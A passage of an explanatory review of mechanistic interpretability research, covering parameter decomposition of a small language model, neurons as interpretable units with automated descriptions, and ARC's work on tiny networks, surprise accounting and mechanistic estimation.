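The full model has four layers and was trained on a subset of the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text and code. VPD decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, but not the token embeddings. It could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only 9,972. On average, 205 pieces had an importance above zero at each position in the text.

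Those 205 pieces contain roughly 1–3% as many numbers as the 24 matrices, so the description of a single prediction is much shorter than the original weights. The whole collection isn't clearly shorter, because its 9,972 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers.

Many pieces respond to recognisable things, such as opening brackets, coordinating conjunctions or the word "it". In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece matter on nearly every token, and together direct attention to recent tokens. When Braun and colleagues removed the query piece, this attention fell sharply in all the heads that had shown it. Because the behaviour is spread over several heads, studying only the best-known "previous-token head" would have missed part of the mechanism.

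### How large is the gap?

The team ran the model with different sets of pieces switched on and matched each loss to a point in the full model's training. Every row below except the first leaves out the remainder Δ.

| What is running | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every piece at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random strengths, as in training | 2.84 | 26.9% |
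| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% shows only that the pieces nearly add up to the original weights. Standard linear algebra can split any matrix into rank-one pieces that add up to it exactly. That split would score 100% here without identifying anything.

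When strengths are random, a piece with zero importance still runs at half strength on average. The 26.9% therefore includes a lot of computation that is unnecessary according to the explanation.

The best estimate of how much VPD has identified is 11.8%. The model behind this figure keeps every piece with any importance at a given token and removes the rest, as a partial model should. The cutoff of 0.1 gives almost the same loss, so the pieces with very low importance contribute little. The last two rows are harsher tests, because they weaken or remove pieces that VPD rates as partly needed.

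Removing the unneeded pieces raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so together they do make some difference. The random part of training rarely covers this case, because random strengths almost never switch off thousands of pieces at once. The adversary seems to help, since a version trained without it had a higher loss, especially when the unneeded pieces ran at low strength.

The 11.8% is also an upper limit on what people understand, because it counts every identified piece whether or not anyone can explain it. A language model wrote most of the labels from example texts, using up to eight words per piece. Braun and colleagues found several labels that missed part of what a piece responded to.

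### Removing pieces to do harm

The team gave the adversary more and more optimisation steps on a batch of 128 texts to see how much the unneeded pieces could change the output.

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the full model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model still generated text that made some sense. By 320 steps, the divergence was more than half of the 67 nats measured with all weight matrices set to zero.

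Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition shouldn't survive every attack. In a model with superposition, circuits that aren't in use still add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 unused pieces each change a logit by 0.01, half up and half down. With all of them on, the changes cancel, but an adversary that removes only the pieces with negative effects raises the logit by 50. The model would fail this test even if VPD had found exactly the right pieces.

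To limit this problem, they made the adversary use the same settings for every text in the batch, so it couldn't tailor its attack to the noise in one text. This helps their argument in general but makes the results above more worrying, because an attack that works on 128 texts at once probably exploits some real flaws in the decomposition. The team thinks much greater robustness is possible but isn't sure how much is enough. They suggest requiring the model to keep working after the removals people would actually want to make. For example, removing the pieces that matter for biology shouldn't change its predictions on other subjects.

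### Six pieces or 150?

Adversarial tests also change which circuits look complete. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. The team first searched for the pieces needed for this prediction without an adversary, and kept only six. Four carry information about the princess's gender to the word "lost", and the other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

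With only those six pieces on, the probability of "her" was 89.5%, higher than in the full model. But when an adversary could set the strengths of the other pieces that had mattered on this text, the probability fell below 0.05%. Repeating the search with an adversary kept 150 pieces, which gave a probability of 44.3% under attack.

The six pieces promote "her" but can't suppress computation elsewhere that favours other words. Removing everything else hides this weakness. Braun and colleagues think the result casts doubt on small circuits that other researchers have found, and it agrees with Drori's finding that pruning can produce a circuit for a nonsensical task. Still, the small circuit contains an important part of the mechanism, since removing one of its pieces from the full model changed the top prediction to "his".

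Even the larger circuit shows only how strongly one piece affects another on this prompt. Nobody could use it to calculate the prediction without the original model. MLP neurons combine the signals from several pieces in nonlinear ways, which the team has only begun to study.

### Comparison with transcoders

Braun and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders trained on the same model. VPD had a smaller gap than the transcoders at the same level of activity, whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP layer or active parameters. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to imitate each layer's output separately.

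For a fairer comparison, the team trained new transcoders on the final predictions. They also varied the transcoders' inputs, using either original inputs from the unmodified model or altered inputs that include the errors of earlier transcoders. The figures below are for ordinary transcoders, not cross-layer ones.

| Method | Rise in loss with original inputs | Rise in loss with altered inputs |
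|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with altered inputs | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD, pieces with importance above 0 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD's lead disappears when the transcoders are trained and tested in the same way. A replacement model that runs on its own has to use altered inputs, and on those inputs the best transcoders perform about as well as VPD.

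The transcoders' failures in the mismatched tests still show that transcoders trained with altered inputs partly learn to correct each other's errors, so they can work well together without imitating the original layers. VPD can't compensate in quite this way because its pieces have to add up to the original weights. However, VPD's figures here are higher than the 0.23 nats for masking the whole model in the main results, even though they cover only the MLP layers, so the two tests probably aren't directly comparable.

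VPD also seems to avoid splitting one general feature into many narrow ones. When the team varied VPD's capacity from half to four times the original, the number of pieces in regular use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to capacity.

Although the number of pieces is stable, the pieces themselves vary when VPD is run from different random starts. When the team matched each piece to its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the write directions and 0.52 for the read directions, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ordinary transcoders trained to imitate each layer scored 0.81. Braun and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a piece may usefully describe the network without being the unique mechanism behind a behaviour.

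### Editing the model by hand

If a piece does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. The team tested this on a piece in the third layer's MLP that matters on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of "o", so the model tended to produce the surprised face ":o" instead.

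They compared this edit with LoRA adapters, which are small trained changes to the same weight matrix. Adapters trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit but disturbed other text more. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better on both. The edit is therefore good evidence that the team understood what the piece does, but it isn't the best way to change the model when training examples are available. The team chose emoticons because a few pieces seemed to handle them exclusively, and calls the example cherry-picked.

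A hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, trained selected pieces of the same model instead of editing them by hand. Results improved when the author switched to training just the one piece whose label mentioned only German. This is a second sign that the labels can help people make targeted changes, though it is also a single, informal case.

### Larger models

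The team's announcement, narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The compute required could be a problem. Training the importance network alone took about twice as much compute as training the 67-million-parameter model, if compute is estimated as parameters multiplied by training tokens.

In a discouraging outside test, *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three larger models. A language model was shown four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and was asked to find the odd one out. For VPD's pieces in Gemma-2-2B, it was right 20% of the time, the same as guessing. On the original small model, VPD's pieces had done about as well as transcoder features in a similar test, once importances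 below 0.1 were ignored.

Cao and colleagues scored 62% with their own method, which links each piece to a feature in the model's activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's immediate output. VPD learns from the final predictions, so its training signal has to pass back through every later layer. Adding their local objective to VPD improved its pieces, but their method still did better.

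The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method. A score equal to guessing may mean that VPD's training failed. Braun and colleagues warn that several of VPD's settings usually need careful tuning for each new model. The test also covered only one matrix per model, so it can't show how large the performance gap would be if VPD decomposed a whole model of that size.

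## Using the model's own neurons and written descriptions of them

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and concluded that people can study them directly. Transcoders and parameter decomposition start from the opposite view, that a network's original neurons are too tangled to serve as parts, so researchers have to train something better. Six months after publishing VPD, Goodfire argued that this view is mostly wrong.

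In most recent language models, an MLP neuron takes two measurements of the residual stream, called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(*x*) = *x* / (1 + e^−*x*)

The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream. SiLU leaves large positive gate values almost unchanged but shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero. A gate of 4 and an up value of 3 therefore give an activation of about 11.8, while −4 and −3 give about 0.2. Because the up value can have either sign, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers often treat the two signs as separate units.

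Arora and colleagues had already found some evidence that neurons work well as circuit components. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the behaviour, and removing them destroyed almost all of it. Earlier comparisons had understated how well neurons work because they used the MLP layer's output, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger.

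Transcoders also recover many of the original neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in the later layers of most models they tested, about half or more of transcoder activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron. In their largest transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only about 22,000 features were stable between training runs. About half of these matched one of the layer's 20,480 neuron poles.

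### Keeping only the strongest activations

Tigges and colleagues kept the neurons that fired most strongly on each token and set the others to zero. They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs (experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts to zero raised the loss by 2.9%.

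That gap is small but probably not negligible. In Goodfire's 67-million-parameter model, a 2.9% rise would take the loss from 2.71 to 2.79 nats, a level the full model reached somewhere between 27% and 82% of the way through training. The equivalent figure for Qwen could be quite different, and calculating it would require Qwen's training history.

The average loss also did not capture all the damage. To restore the model's reasoning, Tigges and colleagues needed "double-negative" activations, presumably those where the gate and the up value are both negative. SiLU makes most of these weak, so a rule that keeps only strong activations will discard nearly all of them. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the four possible sign combinations of a neuron's gate and up value sometimes have quite different functions.

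Grammar may depend on weak activations too. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* reports that zeroing only the negative inputs to the activation function in a small set of neurons made a model's grammar much worse. Zeroing them in many more neurons outside this set left grammar largely intact, even when the overall damage to the model's predictions was equal.

Keeping only the strongest neurons doesn't always work without further training. When Shabalin and Piotrowski tried it on Gemma 3 4B, the predictions diverged a lot from the full model's until they added their trained linear correction. However, they favoured keeping around 50 neurons per layer, while Tigges and colleagues kept 320.

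In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether Goodfire's result holds for other models. The test allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

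The number of neurons matters more than the share for anyone trying to understand a model's computation, because a person can't follow 286,000 neurons for every token, even if each has a clear meaning.

The post also disputes how Goodfire counted neurons. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token in addition to the experts the router picks, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but including the shared expert raises this to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers it to 12%. This doesn't overturn the finding that most activations are dispensable on average, but the headline figure looks a little too good.

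The router may also make neurons seem more selective than they are, because each expert processes only the tokens the router sends it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

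### Does each neuron have one job?

Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped start the circuits work at OpenAI, makes the broader argument for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

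The essay rejects superposition as the explanation for the confusing neurons in early image models. Much of the early circuits work studied InceptionV1, and almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things.

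Cammarata also withdraws a well-known example from *Zoom In*, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination, but Cammarata now says that none do. According to the essay, most neurons that still seem to have several meanings began with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" later came to respond to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

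This is a good reason to distrust the old examples, but it doesn't rule out superposition in language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 50 random neurons with 50 random autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons were significantly harder to interpret and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Some narrow concepts also seem to have no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, but this almost never happened with neurons. In another case, Gemma 3 4B represented "red" with three neurons that each had other meanings.

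As Cammarata says, the 90% depends heavily on how many weak activations researchers count. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. In Cammarata's experience, including weaker activations mostly adds related things. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's automated tests, however, neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to tell apart as those of transcoder features, but neurons did noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations.

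Tigges and colleagues focus on activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd, because they found that these account for most of the neuron's influence. This is reasonable for describing a neuron's main function, but these activations are only about 6% of the total, and the trouble with reasoning suggests that some of the other 94% matter.

The result also depends on what counts as one job. Tigges and colleagues grouped a neuron's activations into "modes" by what caused them and how later neurons used them, rather than by how similar the texts look. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others.

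It can help to describe a neuron's effect on the model's output as well as when it fires. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for both a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely, but an automated description of when it fires didn't mention John.

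In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a neuron's output may be fairly easy to interpret even when it is hard to say what makes the neuron fire.

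Neurons are already useful for some practical work that doesn't require a complete account of what a neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text, which worked better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

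### Predicting when a neuron fires

Written descriptions of neurons have improved a lot since OpenAI's first large attempt. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the team scored these predictions against the real activations. OpenAI reported that descriptions of just over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. Cammarata's essay gives the share of interpretable neurons in that project as about 1.7% by its most generous measure.

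Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it, then gave the descriptions to a judge model. The judge was 95% accurate at predicting whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the alternative was random text. The descriptions also helped produce text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are quite good evidence that the descriptions identify what a neuron responds to most strongly.

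These results can't be compared directly with the 2023 scores, because the tests and models differ and the newer work focuses on strong activations. The improvement could come from better descriptions, neurons that are easier to describe, or both. OpenAI had already found that stronger models wrote better descriptions, and that training a model with a different activation function made its neurons easier to describe.

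Random text is also a fairly easy comparison. A neuron for contract law will rarely fire on a recipe, so the description "words about law" would pass the test even though it doesn't distinguish contracts from criminal trials. In another LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on stranger material, including gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Explanations would be most useful for safety in these cases. Neither this post nor inneratom-ai's had received a reply in its comments.

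A harder test is to remove a neuron's real activations and substitute predicted ones. In high-activation regimes, the judge's token-by-token predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and the best possible substitution could repair 8, a score of 73% would mean repairing about 5.8. *Automated Interpretability* describes a similar substitution test in the 2023 work, but the descriptions now seem good enough to make the test worth using.

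### Running the model on predictions

The 2.9% gap and the 73% score measure different things. In the first test, the remaining neurons still calculate their activations from the original weights, and the model has to calculate even the weak activations before it can discard them. This requires no understanding of any neuron, so the small gap shows only that strong activations account for most of the computation. The second test does depend on the descriptions, but the 73% is a score for individual neurons and doesn't show what would happen if predictions replaced thousands of neurons at once.

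Nobody seems to have run a language model that way on its own neurons, even for one layer, so there is no loss to compare with the 2.9%. The closest experiment is still Paulo and Belrose's, which replaced one transcoder's activations in Pythia 160M and left the model about as good as a checkpoint 10–15% of the way through training.

They also tried replacing only some of the transcoder's units. Replacing randomly chosen units did more harm than deleting them, while replacing those with the best descriptions did slightly less. Without a statistical correction to the predictions, they couldn't preserve the model's performance while replacing even 20% of the units. The results improved, and were better than deleting the units, when the correction used the true distribution of activations on the test prompts. But that information wouldn't be available in a model made only of descriptions.

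Goodfire's descriptions may be much better, but a judge using them would probably still switch on many neurons by mistake. Suppose the original router keeps choosing the experts and the judge misjudges 5% of inactive neurons on each token. With 320 of 4,096 neurons active, it would wrongly switch on about 189 others in every layer. That ratio is far better than in Paulo and Belrose's example, where a predictor with 99% specificity would mark about ten times as many units active as it should. But the 95% accuracy applies to whole passages compared with random text, so the error rate on single tokens could be higher.

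The number of predictions required is another obstacle. Paulo and Belrose needed 327 million to test one layer of a small model on 10,000 tokens. Qwen's chosen experts alone would need 4,096 predictions per layer for each token. Mistakes in one layer would also change the correct activations for neurons in the next.

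## Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

When researchers fail to explain a language model completely, it is hard to tell whether the reason is the model's size or that their methods don't work. Very small networks help to separate these possibilities. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of them from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32. ARC has also put a lot of work into understanding one with 432 parameters but has not succeeded.

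These networks are not language models. Each does a simple task, such as finding the second-largest number in a sequence, so an explanation doesn't have to cover facts or grammar, and experiments take almost no compute. Hilton argues that because language models can easily do the same tasks, fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. The argument isn't conclusive, because a language model might do the task in a tidier way than a network with only 16 neurons. Still, a method that can't explain a network with 432 parameters seems unlikely to completely explain one with billions.

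### Explanations as estimates

ARC treats an explanation of a network's performance as a mechanistic estimate, meaning a figure for its accuracy or loss that follows from the network's structure. Running the network on 1,000 inputs and counting the right answers doesn't qualify, because this relies on the assumption that other inputs will give similar results. If a network has to choose between ten positions, an estimate of 10% accuracy made without looking at the weights is mechanistic, but very poor.

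ARC's test differs from running a partial model. Goodfire found its partial model's loss of 2.94 nats by running it on text, so by ARC's standard the figure is a measurement and not an explanation. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, applies the same rule to a network's parts. Seeing two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples does not show that they do so in general. Much of the evidence for circuits in language models comes from samples in this way. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

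The Alignment Research Center's standard is looser in one respect, because people don't have to understand the explanation. According to *Competing with sampling*, the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, as long as an algorithm can use it to make good estimates.

One way to judge an estimate is by its squared error for a given amount of computation, compared with random sampling. If a network's true accuracy is *p*, sampling *N* inputs gives

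mean squared error = *p*(1 − *p*) / *N*

The 432-parameter network has an accuracy of 95.3%, so estimating this accuracy from 10,000 samples would typically give an error of about 0.2 percentage points. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate that takes as much computation as 10,000 runs has to be at least that close. One estimate could be close by luck, so ARC adds enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy, then averages the squared error over many noisy versions of the network. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it gets suitable hints about the network's structure.

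### Surprise accounting

ARC's stricter test, surprise accounting, asks how surprising a network's behaviour still is once someone has explained it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates surprise accounting with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs, and its output is TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips that all come up heads, or 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Using this fact as an explanation adds 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND, but reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.

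| What the explanation uses | Its own surprise (bits) | Remaining surprise (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates in the circuit's two halves | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With all the patterns together, one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the circuit reduces to "A or not A", which is always true. The NOT gates alone barely improved the total, although the complete explanation depends on them. A correct partial explanation can therefore add almost nothing to the total until someone finds the rest.

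ARC says it fully understands a network when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Greenblatt's standard uses the same unit. If one in 1,000 random settings of the weights performed as well as the trained ones, training would have supplied about 10 bits. Long explanations score badly unless the network contains as much information as they do. A lookup table can count as a full explanation of memorised facts, but only if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

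### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and then give each position a score. The highest score should go to the position of the second-largest number. After each number, the network updates its hidden neurons:

new values = ReLU(*W* × old values + *v* × next number)

ReLU turns negative results into zero. A final matrix converts the hidden neurons into scores after the last number.

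| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

The task is to find the smaller of two numbers, *a* followed by *b*. In the hand-built version, one neuron holds max(0, *b* − *a*) and the other holds max(0, *a* − *b*). If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, so the first position gets the higher score.

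The trained 10-parameter network works almost the same way. The difference between its two scores is always *pa* − *qb*, where *p* and *q* are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four regions, *p* and *q* differ only in a direction that can't cause mistakes. In the other two they should be equal, and they match to about 1 part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only when *a* and *b* are nearly equal, and its predicted error rate is 1 pair in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. The measured rate is very close, and finding it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

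The explanation's total surprise is about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits, comparing *p* with *q* in four regions adds 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each. Almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training supplied, because training probably had to make *p* and *q* nearly equal. This judgement is rough but reasonable for such a small network.

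Checking every region would take too many steps to count as a good explanation of the 32-parameter network, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to reduce the number of checks. Two versions of the estimate, which use different symmetries, are about as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. *AlgZoo* is less definite about whether this amounts to full understanding.

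### Where the explanation stops

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so ARC couldn't use the same approach on the 432-parameter network. It looked for neurons that calculate something recognisable and found five:

- Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one.
- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that.
- Neuron 7 holds the amount by which the latest number falls short of the largest so far.
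- Neurons 6 and 1 do the same as neuron 7, but ignore the second-latest and third-latest numbers respectively.

Suppose the network has read 3, 5 and 4. Neuron 7 holds 1, because 4 is one less than 5. Neuron 6 leaves out the 5, so the largest number left is 4 and the neuron holds 0. The difference between the two neurons shows that 5 was the largest number, and the largest number left without it is the second-largest overall. ARC's hand-built version extends this idea to all ten positions.

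These descriptions follow from the weights, and researchers have no such descriptions for most neurons in language models. But they cover only 5 of the 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have many more strong connections. They are also approximate, and the errors matter more for more complicated neurons. ARC has no way to calculate from the five descriptions that the network gets 4.7% of sequences wrong.

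The hand-built version doesn't fill this gap. It shows a good way to do the task, but the trained network may do it differently. The hand-built network is more accurate and has six more neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones. A hand-built network is better evidence of how the original works when its parts closely resemble the original's, as they did for curve detectors.

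*AlgZoo* challenges researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network, and says that matching it on most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major breakthrough. Volunteers have since described more of the network's behaviour. One closely fitted the activity of four neurons using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another noticed that the pattern of active neurons is quite predictable after a large number arrives, so the remaining steps reduce to linear algebra. Both relied heavily on observing the network as it ran, and neither reported an estimate that matched sampling.

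### Proving a minimum accuracy

A mathematical proof is an even stricter kind of explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has about 8,300 parameters but a fairly simple mechanism. Its one attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the whole number just below it, and copies what it attends to.

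Each proof combines a calculation on the weights with an argument that the result can't exceed the true accuracy. The team wrote 102 versions, using different parts of their explanation. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The table shows three versions, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Method | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
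|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also assume the worst about groups of small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

Unexplained dimensions are the values that someone would still have to fill in by observation, even if the explanation's assumptions about structure were right.

Checking every input gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network. The proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy uses the fact that the attention head's output is a weighted average. To show that the network handles 12, 50, 7, 30 correctly, it is enough to check simpler inputs such as 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30. This reduces computation by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Reducing computation further, by only another factor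 of 16, lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

The shorter proof loses those 25 points because it assumes the worst case for several parts of the calculation separately, even when those cases can't occur together. Small parts of the weights that the explanation ignores can weaken the guarantee more. A table determines how much each number attends to each other number, and one simple pattern in it is about 620 times stronger than the next. Simplifying the whole table to that pattern lowered the guarantee only slightly, to 67.5%. But the table is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

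A thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but they could add up to 10. A proof has to allow for 10 unless someone can show why the errors don't all have the same sign. Multiplying out the matrices avoids the problem but makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small. This would be a serious obstacle in a model with dozens of layers.

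The same weakness makes the proofs useful for grading explanations. Proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for networks whose attention tables were closer to a single pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging mechanistic explanations in general, because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

ARC funded this work but doesn't think proofs will scale to large networks. Its alternative is to assume that leftover errors are unrelated unless someone finds a pattern in them. People reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. For the same transformers, an ARC estimate that roughly followed the 95.3% proof came much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees did. However, an undiscovered pattern in the errors could make the estimate wrong.

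### Random networks are easier

Assuming there is no pattern works best when there is none. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied networks with random, untrained weights. Its main test used four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights, more than 750 times as many as in the network on which ARC failed.

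The method starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the neurons' average activations and how they vary together, without running the network on any input. For more precision, it also tracks more complicated departures from a normal distribution. In some cases it matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the computation. Its advantage was larger for rare events, where sampling may not produce a single example. The method performs worse on deeper networks.

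The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains why the method doesn't yet work on trained networks. Training can make a few specific departures from the normal distribution very important, and the method doesn't identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply hints and update them at every training step. The difficulty seems to depend less on the number of weights than on how training has changed them. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, extended the approach to several mathematical problems, but these also had no learned parameters.

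The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimation methods on random networks. It said good estimates for trained networks were hard to produce "even for tiny models". The contest opened in late May 2026, and its final phase, which closed on 17 October, used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons.

ARC had also hoped to prove that some mechanistic method always does strictly better than sampling. With such a proof, researchers could have asked AI systems to search for any method that beat sampling, without having to define "mechanistic". On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not refute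 the weaker matching sampling principle.

Another problem with the plan was that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, also often beat ordinary sampling but explain nothing about the network. The 432-parameter challenge could have the same problem. AI systems may soon reach the required score, but people would still have to judge whether the winning method derives the accuracy from the weights or just samples more cleverly.

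## What a gap does and does not show about understanding

A small performance gap doesn't prove that anyone has explained the network, and neither would a winning score on ARC's 432-parameter challenge. A large gap is also hard to interpret, because a partial model can predict badly even when its builders have found most of the mechanisms that matter.

### What can cause a large gap

A large gap is usually due at least partly to mechanisms in the full model that nobody has found, but these could be a few important mechanisms or a great many trivial ones. Language models learn many facts and habits that each help on very few tokens, and leaving them all out would raise the loss a lot.

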